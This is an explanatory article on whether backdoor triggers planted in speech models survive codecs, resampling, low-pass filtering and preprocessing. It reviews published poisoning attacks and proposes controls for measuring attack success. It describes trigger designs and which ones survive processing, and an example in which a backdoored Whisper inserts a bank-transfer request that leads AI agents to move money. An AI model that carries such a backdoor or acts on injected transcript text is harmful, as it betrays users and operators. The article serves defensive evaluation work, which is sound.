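# Do audio backdoor triggers survive codecs, resampling and speech preprocessing?

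## What happens to a recording before a speech model hears it?

A backdoor in a speech model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a sound added to the recording or a change to the speech itself. The model works normally on all other recordings, so routine testing tends to miss the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook example from computer vision, in which a street-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker is on it.

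Software resamples, compresses, trims and cleans a recording before converting it into a table of its energy at different frequencies over time, which the neural network takes as input. Engineers designed these steps to make calls cheaper and recognition more accurate, not to stop backdoors, but any of them can erase a trigger. An attack that works on laboratory files may work just as well on a phone call, or not at all.

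Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, planted a backdoor with a typewriter click. Their model takes a recording and a written instruction and answers in text, for instance with the speaker's emotion. They mixed the 220-millisecond click into about 8% of the training recordings and relabelled those recordings "angry". Training examples that carry the trigger, usually with a false label, are called poisoned data. A model trained on them alongside clean ones learns to recognise emotion, but also learns to associate the click with anger. When the test recordings contained the click and the speaker was not angry, the model still answered "angry" 99% of the time, which is its attack success rate. On recordings without the click, it was right 64% of the time (its benign accuracy), compared with 61% for the same model trained on clean data,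 so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

Attackers often need to poison very little data. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, reached a 100% attack success rate on single spoken commands by poisoning less than 1% of the training set. Attackers can also keep the labels correct. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FlowMur*, added their trigger only to recordings that already belonged to the target class, so an inspector would find no mislabelled examples. Attackers usually get in through data or models that developers obtain from others, since few developers collect and train everything themselves.

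A backdoor can do more damage than a wrong label. Krčo and colleagues altered Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, so that it added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. They then passed those transcripts to AI agents in a sandbox. Depending on the agent, 48% to 82% of the transcripts with the request led to a transfer.

### Sound as numbers

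A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate, in hertz (Hz). Hugging Face's primer *Introduction to audio data* gives the example of five seconds of sound sampled at 16,000 Hz, which become 80,000 numbers. The waveform is a plot of these samples against time.

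The highest frequency a recording can represent is half its sampling rate, because the converter needs at least two samples per cycle to capture a tone's rise and fall. This limit, called the Nyquist frequency, is 22,050 Hz for a compact disc, which is sampled at 44,100 Hz, and 24,000 Hz for most modern audio equipment, which runs at 48,000 Hz. Speech models commonly use a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, which limits them to 8,000 Hz. Hugging Face calls this sufficient because the audible frequencies of speech lie below that limit. That is slightly overstated, as an "s" has plenty of energy higher up, but speech recognisers work without it. At a sampling rate of 8,000 Hz, which has a limit of 4,000 Hz, speech sounds muffled.

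So an ordinary recording can hold a lot of sound that a speech model never receives. People do not hear all of it either, since most adults hear nothing above 17,000 Hz by the age of 30, according to GRAME's *Audio Signal Processing Fundamentals*.

The waveform is one description of a sound, and the spectrum is another. Fourier analysis, as Mueller (2015) explains it, compares a signal with pure tones of many frequencies and gives each frequency two numbers. The magnitude is the strength of that tone in the signal, and the phase is its timing, meaning where in its cycle the tone stands at the start. In symbols, one component is

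A · cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the frequency, t the time, A the magnitude and φ the phase. Suppose the whole recording starts τ seconds later. The component becomes A · cos(2πft + φ − 2πfτ). Its magnitude is still A, but its phase has moved by 2πfτ. For a 300 Hz tone and a delay of one millisecond, that is three tenths of a cycle. A signal-processing textbook from the chip maker Analog Devices illustrates this by sliding a waveform sideways in stages and plotting the phase each time; the figure omits the magnitude because it never changes.

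Software can convert a waveform into magnitude and phase and back without loss, but it cannot do this with magnitude alone. Many machine-learning systems still drop the phase, because the strengths of the frequencies already distinguish one vowel from another. Dropping it removes any trigger that consists only of phase.

### The triggers researchers have planted

Published attacks differ a great deal in what they add or change. The main families are these:

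- Ultrasonic tones lie above human hearing. Koffas and colleagues used a tone at 21,000 Hz. Their speech recordings had a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, which cannot hold such a tone, so they first had to convert the whole dataset to 44,100 Hz.
- Added everyday sounds are audible but unremarkable: the typewriter click, birdsong, a whistle, background noise. In *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), environmental sounds served as triggers for Whisper.
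- Padding is silence or filler at the beginning or end of a recording, where the length or position of the added stretch acts as the signal.
- Phase changes shift the timing of some frequency components and leave their strengths alone.
- Changes of pitch, speed or loudness alter the speech as a whole. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, raised the pitch of a recording and used the change to mask a short high tone. They left loudness out, on the ground that it varies too little to carry a dependable signal.
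- A particular speaker's voice can be a trigger too. Cai and colleagues used voice-conversion software to give recordings another person's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. Krčo and colleagues needed no conversion when they used the model, because the person's own everyday speech set off the backdoor.

A trigger's survival depends more on whether it is separate from the speech or part of it than on whether people can hear it. A filter can in principle remove a separate tone or click and leave the words intact. Lan and colleagues object to ultrasonic triggers because speech recognisers commonly include low-pass filters, which remove high frequencies and therefore the trigger. Cai and colleagues raised the pitch of the entire recording partly to avoid this problem. A low-pass filter does not lower the pitch again, and no filter can remove a speaker's identity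 without changing the voice.

Trimming a recording also shifts the remaining audio, which matters because some backdoors rely on the trigger being at a fixed point. Lan and colleagues designed theirs to work at any point, because an attacker near a live conversation cannot know when somebody will start talking.

How much of the trigger must reach the model depends on the task. Fortier and colleagues needed only one click to control the emotion label. To replace a whole transcript with a sentence of their own, they had to repeat the click throughout the recording, roughly a second apart, because one click failed and so did three in a row. A processing step that deletes a single click would defeat the emotion attack but might leave most of the transcription trigger intact.

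### One utterance, from microphone to model

Suppose a caller opens a clinic's web page and tells its voice agent, "Move my appointment to Tuesday." The browser sends the audio by WebRTC, the standard that lets browsers exchange live sound and video. The first steps described here follow the usual order for such a call, as given by Fora Soft, a developer of video-call software.

The microphone picks up the voice and the sound of the room, and software on the caller's device then cleans the signal. Echo cancellation removes the sound of the device's own loudspeaker, and noise suppression reduces sounds it classifies as non-speech, such as a fan or traffic. Mozilla says both are likely to be on by default in Firefox, but warns developers that defaults vary between browsers and devices. Two callers using the same speech model may therefore send it differently processed audio without choosing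 to.

The audio next passes through a codec, a pair of programs that compresses it for sending and unpacks it on arrival. *WebRTC Audio* (Valin and Bran, 2016) requires every WebRTC endpoint to support two codecs: Opus, a modern one that discards part of the signal to save data, and G.711, an old one from the telephone network. The network carries the compressed audio in small packets. These arrive at uneven intervals, so a jitter buffer holds them briefly and releases them steadily. The decoder then turns them back into samples. On a good connection, all this takes about a tenth of a second. The decoded waveform resembles the one that entered the encoder and usually sounds much the same, but a lossy codec such as Opus changes the sample values.

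What happens on the server depends on the service. OpenAI publicly documents much of the process for its Realtime API, which developers use to build voice agents. The browser can send microphone audio over WebRTC to a model such as gpt-realtime-2.1, and OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes the exchange as voice to voice, with no intermediate transcript. OpenAI accepts raw audio only at a sampling rate of 24,000 Hz; the alternative is G.711. Developers whose recordings have another rate must resample them, which means computing new samples at the rate the service expects. Audio sampled at 24,000 Hz cannot contain frequencies above 12,000 Hz, which excludes the 21,000 Hz tone.

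The same service offers its own noise reduction, with one setting for headsets and another for laptop and conference-room microphones. If the developer switches it on, it filters the audio before anything else on the server uses it, so the caller's voice goes through noise suppression a second time. Voice activity detection then marks where speech starts and stops, which determines when the service answers and which audio it uses. The basic mode detects speech by volume. By default, it includes 300 milliseconds of audio from before the detected start of speech and treats 500 milliseconds of silence as the end.

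OpenAI lets developers retrieve a caller's audio as it is "after noise cancellation and VAD" (voice activity detection). This is useful for testing voice systems because the recording a tester sends can differ from the one that reaches the model, and testing only the sent recording proves little about the one the model received.

For many speech models, the last preprocessing step is to compute features, a compact description of the sound that the network can use more easily than raw samples. Whisper's front end, the processing between the file and the network's first layer, is public and simple. According to Mintlify's documentation, its loading code decodes the file, mixes stereo down to one channel and resamples it to 16,000 Hz. The software then takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and reduces each slice to the energy in 80 frequency bands, as described in *Robust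 Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches the frequency resolution of human hearing. These energies are called mel features, and Whisper uses their logarithms.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second blocks and pads shorter recordings with zeros. The front end converts each block of 480,000 samples into 3,000 time slices of 80 values each. This halves the number of values to 240,000 and discards the phase.

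These steps are routine. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026), which adapts Whisper to an Indian language, converted public recordings from 48,000 Hz to 16,000 Hz, merged the stereo channels and computed the log-mel features. The conversion removed two thirds of the original frequency range. The paper used these steps because Whisper needs its input in that form, not for security. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) uses the same front end as its baseline, four years after Whisper appeared.

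Real systems omit, repeat or reorder steps, so a result from one pipeline may not hold for another. An uploaded file skips the live network but may already have been compressed as an MP3. Radford and colleagues note that speech systems often use a separate component to detect speech, but they trained Whisper itself to recognise stretches without speech. A phone call has usually lost everything outside the telephone band, about 300 to 3,400 Hz, before it reaches the voice service, and resampling it to 16,000 Hz does not restore the lost frequencies.

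### Three meanings of survival

People who report that a trigger "survives" processing can mean three things. The trigger may still be in the waveform, so that the processed samples contain the sound or the change. It may still be in the features, so that the numbers entering the network differ from those the same speech would have produced without the trigger. Or it may still activate the backdoor, so that the model gives the attacker's output because the trigger is there. If a model takes features as input, a trigger can activate the backdoor only if it leaves a trace in the features, which it can do only if it leaves one in the waveform. But a trigger can remain in the waveform without affecting the features, or affect the features without activating the backdoor.

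A trigger made by changing phase can remain in the waveform but be missing from the features. If an attacker shifts the timing of certain frequencies throughout a recording, the samples clearly differ from the original. But Whisper's front end uses only the magnitudes to compute the energy in each band, so the features are nearly the same with and without the trigger, and the network has almost nothing to respond to.

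A trigger can remain in the features and still fail to activate the backdoor. In one measured case, Krčo and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model to output a fixed phrase whenever the actress Judi Dench spoke. The model did so for 90.2% of her unprocessed clips, but for only 53.2% after they limited the clips to the telephone band. People can still recognise a voice over the phone, but the researchers suggest that some of the cues the backdoor relied on lie outside that band.

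The average covers three copies of the model, each from a separate training run, and the standard deviation across them was 49 percentage points. Because success rates must lie between 0 and 100%, these two figures imply that one copy responded to nearly every clip, one to about 60% and one to almost none. All three received identical features, since the test recordings and the filter were the same. The missing cues may explain why the backdoor almost never worked in one copy, but enough of the voice got through the filter to trigger it almost every time in another, evidently without those cues.

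The kind of survival an assessor can check depends on what they have. With only the recordings, they can look for a trigger in the waveform. If they also know the front end, they can compute the features and compare them. To test activation, they need a backdoored model and recordings without the trigger that have gone through the same processing, because the processing may break the model and make it give the attacker's output even when the trigger plays no part.

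## How can one tell that a trigger survived?

A high attack success rate after processing does not prove that the trigger survived. For example, a model meant to recognise 251 speakers might break down and label every recording as speaker 40. If speaker 40 is the attacker's target, the attack success rate is 100% with or without a trigger.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, planted a backdoor in ECAPA-TDNN, a model that identifies speakers. They then passed the test recordings through a low-pass filter at 3,400 Hz, roughly the highest frequency a phone call carries. The model still gave the attacker's target for 98.92% of the recordings with the trigger. But it named the right speaker for only 13.59% of ordinary recordings, down from 98.89% without the filter. The trigger may have survived, or the filter may have broken the model in a way that favours the attacker's target. The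 attack success rate would look the same in both cases.

### Why a broken model may choose the attacker's answer

With 251 possible answers, it seems unlikely that a broken model would settle on the attacker's. Poisoning makes it much more likely.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) tested image and text models on inputs that were less and less like their training data. The predictions tended towards a constant, close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the network's later layers, so the fixed terms that the network adds whatever the input come to dominate the output.

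Xiong and colleagues relabelled 5% of the training recordings as the target speaker. If all 251 speakers started with equal shares of about 0.4%, the target ended up with about 5.4%, roughly 14 times any other speaker's share. A model that relies only on these frequencies predicts the target every time, because a classifier outputs its highest-scoring label even when that score is only 5.4%.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the model. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts their result for high-dimensional inputs, but treats it as a counterexample to a more general pattern of predictions diverging far from the training data. It also calls the constant answer the more dangerous failure in some respects, because a plausible answer raises less suspicion than a wild one.

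Backdoored image classifiers provide more direct evidence. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) added increasing noise to pictures without a trigger. The backdoored model's predictions moved towards the target class, which they call a "sink", while the same noise had little effect on a clean model. The backdoored model was also very confident in these predictions, whereas a model that falls back on label frequencies should be unsure. The two effects are therefore probably different, but either could inflate an attack success rate.

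Speech models can produce the attacker's output for untriggered recordings even without any extra processing. Krčo and colleagues also planted their Judi Dench backdoor in an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Without the trigger, the model gave the attacker's phrase, "I am hacked", for 0.3% of recordings from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings used in its backdoor training. It did so for 26% of recordings from FLEURS, which was kept out of that training, though this is an average over three copies of the model whose rates varied widely. Their two dedicated speech recognisers never did this on FLEURS, so the problem depends on the model.

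None of this proves that the low-pass filter had such an effect on ECAPA-TDNN. Testing that requires filtering recordings without the trigger and counting how many the model identifies as the target speaker.

### The four measurements

An assessor needs the same recordings with and without the trigger, and needs to run both versions through the model with and without the processing. The trigger has to go in before the processing, as it would in an attack. Each of the four tests measures the share of recordings that get the attacker's output:

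| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | U₀ | S₀ |
| Processed | U₁ | S₁ |

U is the untriggered target rate and S is the attack success rate. The trigger's contribution after processing is

S₁ − U₁

If S₁ is 95% and U₁ is 2%, the trigger accounts for 93 percentage points and has clearly survived. If both are 95%, the trigger accounts for nothing. The unprocessed pair shows whether the backdoor worked before processing and how much of its effect the processing removed.

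All four tests must exclude recordings whose correct answer is the target, because correct answers would otherwise count as successful attacks. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives this as the usual rule for measuring attack success, and it is just as necessary for measuring the untriggered rate.

A low S₁ can also mislead, so the assessor needs the benign accuracy before and after processing as well. If the model still handles ordinary recordings well, the processing has probably removed the trigger or made it too weak to work. If benign accuracy has collapsed too, the trigger may be intact but the model unable to respond to it.

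Krčo and colleagues come close to this design. Their trigger is a person's voice, so their untriggered recordings must come from other people. In their telephone-band test, the model produced the attacker's phrase for 53.2% of Judi Dench's recordings and none of the other speakers', so the attack's success depended on her voice. With background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the rates were 81.4% for her and 2.1% for the other speakers.

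### What the GDBack results show

Xiong and colleagues' trigger, GDBack, is a filter that delays frequencies around 4,000 Hz by up to about 12 milliseconds without changing their strength. They tested it on LibriSpeech with 251 speakers and three models. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector take spectral features as input, while RawNet3 takes the waveform.

For ECAPA-TDNN and the low-pass filter, they report an S₀ of 99.70%, an S₁ of 98.92%, and a U₀ of 0.20%, the last from a separate test on 1,000 recordings. They don't report U₁, the untriggered target rate for filtered recordings.

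Benign accuracy sets a limit on it, though. When the speaker is someone other than the target, a correct answer cannot be the target's name. Only wrong answers can be, so

U₁ ≤ 100% − benign accuracy

and therefore

S₁ − U₁ ≥ S₁ + benign accuracy − 100%

Benign accuracy is 13.59%, so the model assigns at most about 86.4% of untriggered recordings to the target speaker. The trigger therefore accounts for at least about 12.5 points of the 98.92% attack success rate. It could account for nearly all of that rate if the model spread its wrong answers over many speakers. So the published figures are consistent with a trigger that survived the filter almost intact, but also with one that now adds little because the model already assigns most untriggered recordings to the target.

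The limit is approximate because the accuracy test includes the target speaker's own recordings, which a model that always predicts the target gets right. If the target has an equal share of the test recordings (1 in 251), the guaranteed contribution falls from 12.5 to about 12.2 points.

The table gives the results for all four kinds of processing that Xiong and colleagues tried. Each cell contains the benign accuracy, the attack success rate and the smallest contribution the trigger can have made, in percentage points. The last of these follows from the formula above and is not in the paper.

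| Processing | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89 / 99.70 / 98.6 | 99.56 / 98.71 / 98.3 | 99.33 / 94.89 / 94.2 |
| Resampling to 8,000 Hz | 10.32 / 91.81 / 2.1 | 9.98 / 78.40 / nothing shown | 55.60 / 96.72 / 52.3 |
| Low-pass filter at 3,400 Hz | 13.59 / 98.92 / 12.5 | 13.39 / 96.82 / 10.2 | 94.13 / 98.21 / 92.3 |
| Phase jitter | 98.85 / 99.66 / 98.5 | 99.56 / 98.65 / 98.2 | 99.22 / 94.85 / 94.1 |
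| Random all-pass filter | 98.92 / 99.66 / 98.6 | 99.56 / 98.75 / 98.3 | 98.31 / 93.40 / 91.7 |

RawNet3 gives the clearest evidence that GDBack's trigger survived the low-pass filter. With the filter applied, the model still recognised 94.13% of ordinary recordings, so at most about 5.9% of untriggered ones can have been labelled as the target, and the trigger accounts for at least 92 points of the attack success rate. The trigger also clearly survived phase jitter and random all-pass filtering, which both disturb the timing of frequencies and left accuracy almost unchanged on all three models.

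For x-vector at 8,000 Hz, one cannot tell from the figures whether the trigger survived. The model gave the target's name for 78.40% of triggered recordings, but it may have done the same for up to 90.02% of untriggered ones. The trigger may therefore have caused all of the target answers on triggered recordings, or none of them.

RawNet3's attack success rate rose from 94.89% to 98.21% under the low-pass filter. Removing part of the sound would not normally make a trigger work better, so a rise like this is a good reason to check the untriggered rate. The model's errors on ordinary recordings would be enough to explain the whole rise.

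Resampling to 8,000 Hz harmed RawNet3 far more than low-pass filtering at 3,400 Hz, even though audio sampled at 8,000 Hz can hold frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. Lost high frequencies are therefore probably not the whole explanation. Xiong and colleagues do not say whether they converted the recordings back to 16,000 Hz, the rate used in training. Without that step, the speech would in effect reach the model at double speed. They also do not say how steep the filter was, and a gentle one would let some sound above 3,400 Hz through.

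Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the four operations suppresses the attack while preserving accuracy. This conclusion holds whatever the untriggered target rates were, because a filter that ruins the model's accuracy is useless as a defence. But it does not show whether the trigger survived.

Their noise tests on ECAPA-TDNN raise the same problem. When they raised the background noise from 20 to 5 decibels below the speech, the attack success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.2%. Benign accuracy fell from 81.7% to 45.8%, so the part of the attack success rate that can definitely be attributed to the trigger dropped from about 81 points to 44.

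### Clean models, wrong triggers and repeated training

The four measurements separate the trigger's effect from the damage from processing, but they do not show that the trigger works through a backdoor. Some triggers change the input so much that a clean model also gives the attacker's answer.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that text classifiers can give the attacker's label even without a backdoor. It examined attacks that rewrite a sentence in another style, such as that of the Bible, and use the style as the trigger. A backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 94.70% of movie-review sentences rewritten in Bible style, and a model that had never seen poisoned data did so for 79.98%. Some rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and in others the rewriting had changed the meaning so that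 the attacker's label was now correct. The paper proposes subtracting the clean model's rate from the backdoored model's, which leaves about 15 points here. For a trigger made of fixed inserted words, the clean model's rate was 8.92%, against 100% for the backdoored model.

Audio triggers that alter all of the speech, such as a large pitch change, carry a similar risk. A clean model should therefore go through the same four tests. Krčo and colleagues did part of this for a backdoor that reverses the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not". The backdoor succeeded on 35.0% of the target's recordings, and the unpoisoned model made the same changes by mistake in 3.4%.

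The backdoored model still needs to be tested on untriggered audio, even if a clean model is tested too. In Erichson and colleagues' experiment, noise pushed only the backdoored model towards the target. After the low-pass filter, a clean ECAPA-TDNN might perform just as badly as the backdoored one but hardly ever output the target speaker.

Another useful control is a wrong trigger, one that resembles the real one but should not work. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) called for measuring the attack success rate "with a wrong key", which should be 0%. Xiong and colleagues ran such a test on unprocessed audio. The trigger succeeded 98.70% of the time when centred on 4,000 Hz, as in training, but only 0.90% of the time at 3,500 Hz. Repeating the test after the low-pass filter would have been informative. If the wrong trigger had also produced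 the target's name most of the time, the high attack success rate would probably be due to damage from the filter.

Testing one trained model is not enough either, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together, found attacks that succeeded with one seed and collapsed with another. Some also worked after one pass through the training data and failed after the next, so an attack can look successful just because of when training stopped.

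Processing can widen these differences. Across Krčo and colleagues' three copies of Whisper, the standard deviation was 14 points on unprocessed recordings and 49 after the telephone filter. An assessor who had trained only one copy might have concluded either that the backdoor survives phone calls or that phone calls remove it. Xiong and colleagues report a single figure for each model and filter, with no spread across seeds.

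### Transcription

Some attacks on speech recognisers aim to ruin the transcript, so a high word error rate counts as success. This measure is very hard to interpret after processing, because damage from the processing also raises the word error rate.

Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, ran a test that deals with this. They put a backdoor into HuBERT, a general speech model that developers adapt to their own tasks, with a siren as the trigger. They then built a speech recogniser on it and another on a clean copy. For the physical test, they played 204 recordings with and without the siren through a tablet's loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop one metre away. The word error rates were:

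| Recordings | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, no siren | 11.22% | 11.46% |
| Digital, siren | 13.77% | 99.88% |
| Played aloud, no siren | 15.30% | 16.56% |
| Played aloud, siren | 25.11% | 80.71% |

Playback alone raised the backdoored model's error rate on recordings without the siren by only about five points. With the siren, the error rate rose by a further 64 points. A siren makes speech harder for any model to recognise, and it raised the clean model's error rate by about 10 points. Subtracting that leaves roughly 54 points for the backdoor, compared with 86 on the digital files. The trigger survived playback over the air but lost some of its effect.

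A high error rate or attack success rate on triggered audio may not show that the trigger survived unless untriggered audio is tested too. When Yun and colleagues deleted 40% of the audio frames as a defence, the error rate was 99.7% with the siren, but it was already 83.2% without it. Xiong and colleagues also played their trigger over a loudspeaker, and ECAPA-TDNN still identified 96.5% of the recordings as the target speaker. They played only triggered recordings in that test, so there is no benign accuracy for estimating how much the trigger contributed.

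A trigger's survival is easier to judge when the attack inserts a particular sentence. Krčo and colleagues counted a success only when the transcript matched their phrase exactly, and a damaged recogniser that hasn't learned the phrase "I am hacked" is unlikely to write it by accident. But a backdoored model has learned the phrase and could write it without the trigger, so the untriggered test is still necessary, as the FLEURS results show.

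### What a survival report should contain

For each kind of processing, a report should give:

- the attack success rate and the untriggered target rate, before and after processing, on the same recordings and without any whose correct answer is the target;
- the benign accuracy before and after processing or, for transcription, the word error rate with and without the trigger;
- the same figures for a clean model with the same design and training, apart from the poisoned data;
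- the result for each training seed, not just the average;
- the exact processing, including the order of the steps, the steepness of any filter and the sampling rate of the audio that finally enters the model;
- the number of recordings in each test.

If the untriggered target rate is missing, readers can still work out the trigger's minimum contribution from the benign accuracy, as with GDBack, though this is of little use when accuracy collapses. Small tests also make a low rate less certain. Krčo and colleagues used 80 recordings of other speakers, and a model that gives the attacker's output for none of 80 recordings could still have a true rate of almost 4%.

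## What do resampling and band-limiting remove?

Resampling changes the number of samples per second, and band-limiting removes frequencies outside a chosen range. Their effects are easier to predict than those of most other steps because both have known frequency limits. Arithmetic is enough to establish that a trigger wholly outside these limits will disappear, but a trigger partly inside them has to be tested, and researchers have published few such tests.

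### How software lowers a sampling rate

If a laptop records at 48,000 Hz and the speech model needs 16,000 Hz, a low-pass filter, called an anti-alias filter, first removes everything above 8,000 Hz, the new Nyquist frequency. The software then keeps every third sample.

A recording sampled at 48,000 Hz can hold frequencies up to 24,000 Hz, including a tone at 21,000 Hz. Proper conversion to 16,000 Hz filters out that tone and leaves no usable trace of it in the new file.

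If the software skips the filter and just keeps every third sample, the tone moves to another frequency. The remaining samples are 1/16,000 of a second apart, and in that time the tone completes 21/16 of a cycle, which is one whole cycle plus 5/16. A tone at 5,000 Hz completes 5/16 of a cycle in the same time, so it is at the same point in its cycle at every sample. For sample number n,

cos(2π · 21,000 · n/16,000) = cos(2πn + 2π · 5,000 · n/16,000) = cos(2π · 5,000 · n/16,000)

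because adding whole cycles changes nothing. The two tones produce identical samples, and the file now contains an audible whistle at 5,000 Hz, as strong as the original tone. This is aliasing. To find where any tone lands, subtract the nearest multiple of the new sampling rate and ignore the sign. At 24,000 Hz, the rate that OpenAI's Realtime API expects, the same tone would land on 3,000 Hz.

The filter's cutoff has to match the new sampling rate. According to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), most voice-controlled systems filter out sound above 20,000 Hz. That would remove or weaken the 21,000 Hz tone, but a tone at 19,000 Hz, which few adults can hear, would pass. If the software then resampled the audio to 16,000 Hz without another filter, this tone would appear at 3,000 Hz, in the middle of the speech range.

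Real filters also cut off gradually, so a tone at 8,200 Hz may get through a conversion to a 16,000 Hz sampling rate in weakened form and appear at 7,800 Hz. A tone at 21,000 Hz is too far above the cutoff for this to happen.

Conversion from 44,100 Hz is more complicated because 44,100 is not a multiple of 16,000, so the software has to calculate new samples between the old ones. A good converter still filters first, but a crude one just draws straight lines between neighbouring samples, which weakens the 21,000 Hz tone without removing it. The result contains a tone at 5,000 Hz with about 44% of the original amplitude and another at 7,100 Hz with about 37%.

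Standard audio libraries generally filter during resampling, so a missing filter is more likely in hand-written code that simply keeps every third sample. An assessor can check for this by running a 21,000 Hz tone through the converter and looking for a whistle in the output.

A folded tone is still in the waveform, but it may not activate the backdoor. There is no particular reason to expect a model that learned to respond to energy at 21,000 Hz to respond to a tone at 5,000 Hz, unless its training recordings went through the same faulty conversion.

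### Why upsampling restores nothing

Converting the file back to 48,000 Hz does not restore the 21,000 Hz tone. If two recordings differ only in that tone, a proper conversion to 16,000 Hz makes them, for practical purposes, the same file, and no later processing can determine which one had the tone. The software calculates the extra samples from the existing ones, and the range from 8,000 to 24,000 Hz stays empty.

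A file's stated sampling rate is weak evidence of which frequencies it contains. A recording labelled 48,000 Hz may have been resampled to 16,000 Hz and back, in which case its spectrum will usually drop abruptly at 8,000 Hz.

Resampling preserves frequencies below the new limit. The filters in common use delay all frequencies equally, so the remaining components keep their relative timing. Silence is also preserved. Xiong and colleagues compared GDBack with several older attacks, including PaddingBack, whose trigger was 600 samples of padding at 16,000 Hz, or 37.5 milliseconds. At 8,000 Hz the padding would take up 300 samples and last just as long. Changes of speaking speed and slow changes of loudness, which two of the other attacks used, should survive for the same reason. The model itself may or may not still work at the new rate.

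### The ultrasonic trigger

Koffas and colleagues used the 21,000 Hz tone in 2021 in what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on speech recognition with an inaudible trigger. They added the tone to Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words, after upsampling the recordings to 44,100 Hz.

The experiments used ten-word and thirty-word versions of the collection and three small networks, with each configuration trained 15 times. The tone lasted between 20 milliseconds and a full second. On the two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in the features, 200 poisoned recordings were enough for an attack success rate close to 100%, even with a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the word. Longer tones worked with far fewer poisoned recordings. The third network, a recurrent one with an attention layer, was harder to backdoor. Splitting a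 short tone into five pieces spread over the recording often worked better than playing it continuously, because more of the feature frames then contained part of the tone.

Upsampling may have made the attack easier than it would be on recordings made at 44,100 Hz. Upsampling cannot create speech above 8,000 Hz, so that range was empty in every clean example and contained only the trigger in the poisoned ones. Recordings made at 44,100 Hz contain hiss, breath and the upper part of "s" sounds in that range, which the network could confuse with the trigger, though there is probably little of this sound at 21,000 Hz.

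On a system that runs at 16,000 Hz, the attack fails before the audio reaches the model. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling rate must be at least 42,000 Hz, twice the tone's frequency, and that below it an attacker who can poison only a few recordings cannot attack the system. They argue that the attack is still relevant because public speech-to-text services accept higher rates. But a service may accept a 44,100 Hz file and still run its model at a lower rate, as Whisper does. The attack needs a model that itself works on high-rate audio, which is more plausible for music classification, a case Koffas and colleagues also mention, than for speech.

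The hardware is less of an obstacle, because ordinary loudspeakers and a phone's microphone can pass a 21,000 Hz tone. Koffas and colleagues installed a backdoored model in an Android app and played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home-cinema speakers. The attack success rate stayed above 80% up to a metre away with the speakers, but with the laptop it was high only when the phone was right next to it. The trigger worked only while nobody was talking, because speech drowned it out. A front end with a 16,000 Hz sampling rate would still remove the tone.

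Koffas and colleagues suggest a low-pass filter as a defence but did not test one. Cai and colleagues, who used the ultrasonic attack for comparison, also say users can filter out the trigger, but did not test this. The missing test hardly matters for conversion to 16,000 Hz, because audio at that sampling rate cannot contain the tone. It matters more for a 20,000 Hz filter in a system that keeps the high sampling rate. The tone is only 1,000 Hz above that cutoff, so a gentle filter might leave enough of it to activate the backdoor.

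### What gets past a low-pass filter

Some ultrasonic attacks produce a lower-frequency sound inside the microphone. Because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to air pressure, two strong ultrasonic tones arriving together create a weak third tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 25,000 and 30,000 Hz would produce one at 5,000 Hz. This tone forms before any filtering, so a later filter affects it just as it would a 5,000 Hz sound in the room.

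The 2023 survey describes attacks that send whole voice commands in this way, though they need special ultrasonic transmitters. *Hidden in Plain Sound* describes a backdoor by Zheng and colleagues that uses the same effect. The attacker plays ultrasound near the device, but the poisoned training recordings contain the lower-frequency sound that a microphone would register. Resampling to 16,000 Hz keeps the part of that sound below 8,000 Hz.

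A trigger can also be inaudible because it is quiet. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, generated triggers at frequencies that ordinary phones and laptops can play and kept them quieter than the background noise. They report attack success rates above 98.2% on digital files and 81.0% over the air, and say the attack got past defences based on audio processing. Phones and laptops can play sounds well above 8,000 Hz, which is the upper limit for audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, so how much of such a trigger survives conversion to that rate depends on which frequencies it uses.

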